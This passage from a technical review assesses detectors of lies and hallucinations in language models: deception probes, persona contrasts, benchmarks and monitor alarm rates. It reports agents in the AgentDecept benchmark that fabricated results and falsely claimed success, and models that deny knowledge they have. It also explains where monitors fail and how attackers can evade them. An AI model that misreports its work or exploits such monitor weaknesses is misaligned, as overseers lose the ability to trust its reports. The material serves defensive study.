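The repair used about twice as many training examples as the original probe, and these included deceptive conversations with the truth marked. Jayabahu did not test equal numbers of examples, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. Deceptive examples for which the truth is known may also be hard to find in practice. In addition, the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe might be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief.

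Retraining a probe for each new situation can also be misleading. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the system prompt for an unchanged Llama model. He trained one probe on the first version and applied it to the other 14, where its AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he trained a new probe for each version, the range was 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe 0.080 on the same conversations, although both had perfect accuracy with allies. A low score from a retrained probe can therefore reflect a change in the probe rather than in the model, an ambiguity that using a fixed probe avoids.

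Paired-instruction probes do train on deceptive contexts, but their labels are also ambiguous because every example marked as deceptive follows an instruction to deceive. A probe could learn to recognise the instruction's effect on the model's role without learning anything general about lying. Jayabahu mentions the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on MASK, but does not attribute it to aliasing.

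### Honest and deceptive characters

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) proposed building a probe from many characters instead of one pair of instructions, which should make it less dependent on a particular wording. They have a model play several deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and several honest ones, such as a fact checker. They average the model's activations for each role, subtract the average for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones, and score replies along the resulting direction, as with the refusal direction. This persona contrast needs no examples labelled as lies.

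*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the contrast for Llama 3.3 70B and found that it failed on one part of a benchmark called Liars' Bench. In that part, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. At layer 20, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.148, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

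The original deceptive characters controlled what they disclosed, but none of them pretended to be ignorant. Al Zami and colleagues added four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest ones, some of whom really don't know the answer. The next table shows the effect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it lets through, so chance is 0.5. At the threshold used, a detector flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

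| Contrast | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 | Balanced accuracy, layer 40 | AUROC on identical replies, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original characters | 0.148 | 0.593 | 0.500 | 0.715 |
| All characters | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.500 | 0.721 |
| New characters only | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.712 |

The extended contrast, which used all the characters, raised the AUROC to about 0.9 but still did no better than chance at the threshold. This can happen because the threshold came from a different set of conversations. For example, if the ordinary answers in those conversations set the threshold at 2.0, while the lies in this test score about 1.5 and the honest answers about 0.5, the lies all rank above the honest answers but none reaches the threshold.

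The contrast built only from the new characters does not solve this problem, despite a balanced accuracy of 0.910. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. Its balanced accuracy was high only because most honest answers in the test claimed to know something, and it flagged none of those. The wording of the replies explains nearly all of its performance. A rule that called every denial a lie would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

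The last column removes this advantage by using only replies that say "I do not know the answer." A random direction in the activations had about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 0.733, and none of the three contrasts did. The original contrast did beat random directions on Mistral Small 3.1, so in some models, persona contrasts may depend on more than wording.

Al Zami and colleagues then compared 60 general questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded private details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denial of knowledge as the model's reply and recorded the activations. The knowledge direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. The denial is false only for the answerable questions, so a high score should indicate a lie about knowledge.

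The table compares this direction with the level that random directions rarely exceed. It uses only replies with the same wording, except that Gemma's replies share only the opening sentence.

| Model | AUROC, knowledge direction | Level for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

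The gains on Llama and Mistral suggest that the direction responds to something other than wording, but the result on Qwen is marginal and the Gemma test included only 34 lies. The questions that prompted the lies still differ from those that prompted the honest denials, so the direction may partly detect the type of question. It also worked inconsistently on models trained to keep a user's gender secret, with an AUROC of 0.861 on the Llama version, slightly above the random level, and 0.440 on the Mistral version.

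The layer also made a large difference. An ordinary paired-instruction probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.109 on the false claims of ignorance at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. This is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that the layer had a small effect, though they used different tests and averaged over several of them. Even at layer 40, the probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

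Across five kinds of lie on Llama, the additional characters raised the average AUROC from 0.798 to 0.899. About one in six extensions with randomly chosen characters would have helped as much, so the improvement may not have come from pretending to be ignorant. Adding the knowledge direction raised the average only to 0.906, a difference that could be due to chance. It also made the detector worse at low false-positive rates. With thresholds set to flag 1% of each test's own honest answers, it reduced the share of lies caught from 47% to 38%.

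## Results in shared benchmarks and at realistic alarm rates

Most results so far come from papers that introduced the method being tested, and each paper used its own selection of models, questions and competing methods. If one paper reports an AUROC of 0.88 and another reports 0.79, the difference may be due only to the questions. A shared benchmark avoids this problem by testing every detector on the same answers.

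### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of wrong or unsupported answers on 17 datasets, covering trivia, summaries, mathematics, computer code and tool calls. The main experiments used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers saved a main answer, five randomly sampled answers, the token probabilities and the activations, and every detector used these same records. GPT-4o-mini labelled each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and abstentions were excluded from the scoring.

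Of the sixteen detectors, only CCS matches the kinds of contrastive score described so far. The benchmark leaves out DINCO, evidence gain and ratios between two models, so it mostly tests the plain scores that contrastive methods have to beat. The table shows AUROCs for a selection of detectors, with Llama 3.1 8B before the slash and Qwen3 8B after it. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers, and MIND is a probe trained on activations without such labels.

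| Detector | Question answering | Answers based on retrieved text | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 / 0.619 | 0.612 / 0.635 | 0.545 / 0.694 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.729 / 0.621 | 0.700 / 0.540 | 0.788 / 0.672 |
| Average token probability | 0.760 / 0.666 | 0.708 / 0.690 | 0.832 / 0.786 |
| P(True) | 0.716 / 0.769 | 0.730 / 0.567 | 0.629 / 0.793 |
| CCS | 0.555 / 0.582 | 0.544 / 0.569 | 0.526 / 0.509 |
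| SAPLMA | 0.810 / 0.809 | 0.780 / 0.734 | 0.932 / 0.898 |
| MIND | 0.775 / 0.754 | 0.652 / 0.792 | 0.922 / 0.885 |

The rankings change with the task and the model. On Llama, P(True) is slightly better than token probability for answers based on retrieved text and much worse for tool calls. On Qwen, it is much worse for answers based on retrieved text and slightly better for tool calls. For code, three different detectors rank first across the four models.

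Access to activations raised the best results more than the typical ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for detectors that read only text, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities and 0.659 for those that read activations. Among the detectors that read activations, MIND averaged 0.755 and CCS 0.567.

CCS exceeded 0.7 in only three of the 32 combinations of task and model. The test was hard for CCS because Burns and colleagues designed it for yes-or-no questions, and a summary or a piece of code has no obvious negation. SAPLMA had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset as its test questions.

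Sixteen of the published AUROCs lie between 0.50 and 0.51, and none lies below 0.50. Detectors performing at chance should score below 0.50 about as often as above it, so Li and colleagues probably reported whichever direction of each score worked better, as Burns and colleagues did with CCS. This would hide cases where a score works in the opposite direction from the one expected, which matter to anyone who has to choose the direction in advance.

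*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found reversals in three of the six detectors it tested on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These three, which included semantic entropy and a language model acting as judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. The benchmark has only 50 questions in each of three subject areas, so it is weak evidence of how common reversals are.

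### A baseline from the first token

A costly comparison should also beat the cheapest score available. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, propose one that needs no additional model calls. They take the first meaningful token of the answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", and compute

confidence = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the K = 100 most probable tokens at that position, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If one token has 90% of the probability and another 10%, the confidence is 0.93. If ten tokens share the probability equally, it is 0.5.

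The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. The table gives average AUROCs. Semantic agreement is the share of ten samples that have the same meaning as the main answer.

| Score | Answers generated per question | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Semantic agreement | 11, plus a classifier | 0.839 | 0.748 |
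| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for semantic agreement. Its lead was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches semantic agreement. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67. Combining them raised the AUROC by a further 0.021 on average, so the sampled answers add some information, but probably not enough to justify generating ten more answers for every trivia question.

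The result may not extend far beyond short factual answers. The first word of a long explanation usually reveals little about the rest, and answers naming two different people called John can share a first token. The score also can't catch a false answer that the model gives with high confidence. Gabriel and Wang did not compare the score with P(True) or the probability of the whole answer.

They also did not test DINCO, which had a much larger lead over agreement among repeated samples on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B. But answer probability ranked GPT-4.1's short answers slightly better than DINCO did, so simple token scores can be hard to beat. A new method for ranking short answers should have to outperform both first-token scores and repeated sampling.

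### What each comparison costs

How much work a contrastive score takes depends largely on when the comparison happens. The table lists the work each method needs for a new answer, after any training.

| What the method compares | Example | Work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rival answers | DINCO | About ten model calls, plus a small classifier |
| Answers to different questions | Relative confidence estimation | Five to fifteen comparisons |
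| Two models | Log-likelihood ratio | One scoring pass by each model |
| The same answer with and without an image | CEBaG | Two scoring passes |
| Sampled answers with and without a document | CRUX | Twenty generated answers |
| Real and black images | BICR | One pass over the question and image |
| An agent with and without the user's request | MELON | One more agent run at every step |
| Safe and unsafe verdicts | Granite Guardian | One pass by the guard model |
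| A statement and its negation | CCS | Two passes |
| "Yes" and "No" to a follow-up question | The probes trained on FIBS | Two passes |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | Paired-instruction probes | None beyond reading the activations |

Scoring an existing text is usually much faster than generating an answer of the same length, because the model can process all the tokens at once. CEBaG's two scoring passes therefore take little time compared with generating CRUX's twenty answers. BICR and the paired-instruction probes are faster still because they make their comparison only during training, but they need access to the model's activations.

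Li and colleagues measured how long each detector took on 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B. Methods that generate several answers were consistently slower than methods that reuse the probabilities or activations from a single answer. Generating extra answers helped more on reasoning and code than on ordinary questions, where the faster methods often had nearly the same AUROC.

### When the model or task changes

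A method can also lose its advantage when someone applies it to a new model. CCPS compares a model's normal activations with versions that the experimenters have deliberately disturbed. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, start from the idea that a confident choice of token should survive a small push. For each token of an answer, CCPS does the following:

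1. Take the final activations that produced the token.
2. Find the direction that most quickly lowers the token's probability.
3. Push the activations in that direction in five steps of increasing size.
4. Record how the output changes, including how large a push it takes for another token to become the most probable.

A small trained classifier turns these records into a confidence score for the whole answer. Each token requires one gradient calculation and five more passes through the model's output layer, which is much less computation than generating the answer again.

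The 2025 tests covered four language models and three versions of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. CCPS had AUROCs between 0.664 and 0.833, and it equalled or beat its two main competitors in ten of the twelve combinations of model and MMLU version. The 2026 study that introduced BICR, led by the same first author, included CCPS as a baseline on five models that accept images. CCPS averaged 0.631 in that study, compared with 0.766 for a plain probe. On Qwen3-VL-8B its AUROC was 0.449, so it ranked right answers below wrong ones slightly more often than above them.

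Different tuning is a better explanation than unfamiliarity with the method, which is unlikely given who ran the test. Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept the published settings for CCPS but gave BICR and the plain probe 50 tuning trials for each run. The CCPS paper had warned that the size of the pushes might need adjusting for other models. All the trained methods learned only from GQA, while most of the test questions came from other datasets. The result shows that the published version of CCPS doesn't transfer reliably, though a retuned version might do better.

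Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, even when the confidence score needs no training. In an example from *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. Before fine-tuning, it correctly answered yes with a confidence of 0.39. Afterwards, it answered no with a confidence of 0.70. The paper attributes such changes partly to how closely an output resembles the training data, which can raise the output's probability without making it better.

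The experiments combined six models, three tasks (translation, answering questions and mathematics) and twelve scores. They measured each score with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which rejects the least confident outputs first and tracks the average quality of the rest as more are rejected:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

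A PRR of 1 means perfect ordering, 0 means random ordering, and a negative value means that the score tends to reject the better outputs. The paper calls this calibration, but PRR measures ranking. After fine-tuning, PRR was lower in 112 of the 216 combinations and higher in 104. Of these changes, 43 decreases and 47 increases were statistically significant.

The near-even split may be partly an artefact. The published figures for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as 0.209 and −0.208 for a BART model on translation. This suggests that the paper did not reverse the entropy scores, where a higher number means less confidence. If so, a single change in the model would count as a gain for one score and a loss for the other.

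The evidence is stronger for the size of the changes than for their direction. Over ten rounds of training, the PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one round to the next. The best-performing score also changed. In one translation experiment, a score based on the ratio between the probabilities of an answer and a rival did well in the first rounds, but a sum over several likely answers did better later. These changes are a reason to retest a model's confidence scores after fine-tuning.

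Some detectors succeed because of a pattern in the test that has little to do with the evidence. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied captions that mention objects missing from the picture. Models tend to invent more objects towards the end of a caption. A rule that used only a word's relative position in the caption had an average AUROC of 0.805 across six models, compared with 0.813 for the best of seven detectors that used the model's probabilities, activations or attention.

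To test which detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's mention and recomputed its score. They also replaced those sentences with unrelated text, which removed their meaning but left the object in about the same place. By this test, position explained about 20% of the fall in one detector's score, 67% in another's, and 93% and 98% in those of the two detectors based on attention. With a prompt that led models to invent objects earlier in the caption, the detectors that relied on position fell nearly to chance.

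On the two older LLaVA models, the position rule beat every detector. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best detector scored 0.793 and the position rule 0.742. Chen and colleagues also found that adding weaker detectors based on probabilities could improve a combination of stronger ones. They left out methods that run the model twice, including contrastive decoding. Evidence gain should be less exposed to this shortcut, because removing the image while keeping the caption fixed leaves each word's position unchanged, but they did not test this.

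### From AUROC to alarms

Even a stable score with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. One example comes from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that handle email, shopping, payments and similar tasks. Its 477 task variants put agents under pressure, such as a broken file or a conflicting order from someone in authority. A language model then checks the agent's report against the record of the agent's actions.

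In one task, agents had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own "return label", sent it under the original filename, reported success, and received the higher score for task completion. Across nine models, the share of judged runs that contained deception ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To detect such reports, Zhang and colleagues replayed the records through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probes therefore measure how that model processes the record, not what happened inside the agent. This makes the method usable with closed models, but it will probably miss a lie that leaves no trace in the record.

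The probe for falsification (explicit false claims) reached an AUROC of 0.979 on real runs by Gemini agents. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. The test had only 37 deceptive runs, so the 56.8% figure represents 21 runs and has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 71%.

If a company scores 100,000 items once each and 100 of them are bad, the expected number of true alarms is the recall times the 100 bad items. The expected number of false alarms is the false-positive rate times the 99,900 good items.

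| False-positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

Most of the alarms are false because there are 999 good items for every bad one. For half the alarms to be real with 57 bad items caught, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%. If 10,000 of the items were bad instead of 100, the 2% setting would give 5,680 true alarms and 1,800 false ones, so 76% would be real. A test set in which bad cases are common can therefore make a monitor look far more useful than it would be in ordinary use.

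The example simplifies how Zhang and colleagues count. They set the false-positive rate per harmless turn but measure recall per run, and an average run has 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 28% of harmless 16-turn runs would have at least one.

The AUROC suggests that the true figure was lower. An AUROC of 0.979 over runs means that when a deceptive run is paired with a non-deceptive one, the non-deceptive run scores higher in 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of the deceptive runs score below the threshold, and every non-deceptive run above the threshold scores higher than all of them. If b is the share of non-deceptive runs above the threshold, these pairs make up 0.432 × b of the total, so b can be at most about 5%. False alarms must therefore have clustered in a few runs. Even at 5% per run, the 57 true alarms would come with nearly 5,000 false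 ones.

### What a weak alarm is good for

An alarm that is right less than 3% of the time can't justify blocking an action automatically, but people can use it to choose which items to review. At the 2% setting, reviewers would read 2,055 items and find 57 of the 100 bad ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about two on average. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how long a review takes and how much harm one bad item can do.

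A system can also save money by running a cheap score on every item and a more expensive one only on the items that the first score flags. Running a ten-call comparison on all 100,000 items would take a million calls, while running it only on the 2,055 flagged items would take about 20,000. However, the comparison would not catch the 43 bad items that the first score missed, because it would never run on them. *HalluScan* includes a version of this approach that sends different inputs to cheaper or more expensive detectors, and Cherif reports that it reduced costs by a factor of about 1.7.

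The second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it catches half of the remaining bad items and has a 2% false-positive rate. If its errors are independent, about 28 true alarms and 40 false ones remain after both checks, so 42% of the final alarms are real. But if both detectors wrongly flag fiction, and the second flags half of the first one's false alarms, about 28 true alarms and 999 false ones remain, and the share of real alarms is no better than before.

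For ordinary questions, the system can decline to answer when confidence is low, which is called selective answering. It is measured by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 35 wrong, coverage is 70% and risk is 5%. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage and, if the score ranks answers well, also reduces risk.

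Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that each such model has a fixed answer rate, so a low error rate may mean only that it answers fewer questions. The paper therefore compares methods at equal coverage. With better confidence scores, selective answering matches TruthRL, a model trained to abstain, at choosing which questions to answer. TruthRL's remaining advantage is that it gives better answers. A confidence threshold is also easier to change than a trained model, which is useful when one application, such as a medical service, needs fewer errors than another, such as a quiz app.

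### Bounding the error rate

A threshold chosen by eye gives no assurance about future errors. Several recent methods choose it from a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure that works with any uncertainty score:

1. For each possible threshold, find the error rate among the calibration answers that the system would accept.
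2. Calculate an upper confidence bound for that error rate.
3. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target.

Suppose the target error rate is at most 5%, and one threshold accepts 400 calibration answers, 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 3% and the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.8%, so the threshold passes. A stricter threshold that accepts 40 answers, one of them wrong, has a lower observed rate of 2.5%, but it fails because its upper bound is about 11%. This effect of sample size makes rare failures difficult to bound. A tight bound on how often a monitor misses deceptive runs requires many known deceptive runs, and 37 are too few.

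Conformal prediction is a related family of methods that uses calibration data to provide guarantees for new cases. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to provide guarantees on both how often a model answers and how often its answers are right. In the paper's experiments, 75% of the answers were correct when the model did not abstain, an improvement over the other methods tested. A guarantee limits the error rate but does not improve the underlying score, so a weak score can meet a strict target only by rejecting most answers.

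The guarantees also apply only on average. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a conformal guarantee does not make each answer certain. A system with a 5% overall error rate could be wrong on 1% of questions about common topics and 30% of questions about a rare disease.

All of this depends on the new questions resembling the calibration questions. The technical condition is exchangeability: shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified risk bounds without this condition. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on separate data, but claims no formal guarantee for cases where the data change. New users or a new fine-tuned model can break the condition. An attacker who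 searches for prompts that score as safe also breaks it, so a bound calculated from ordinary prompts doesn't apply to jailbreaks.
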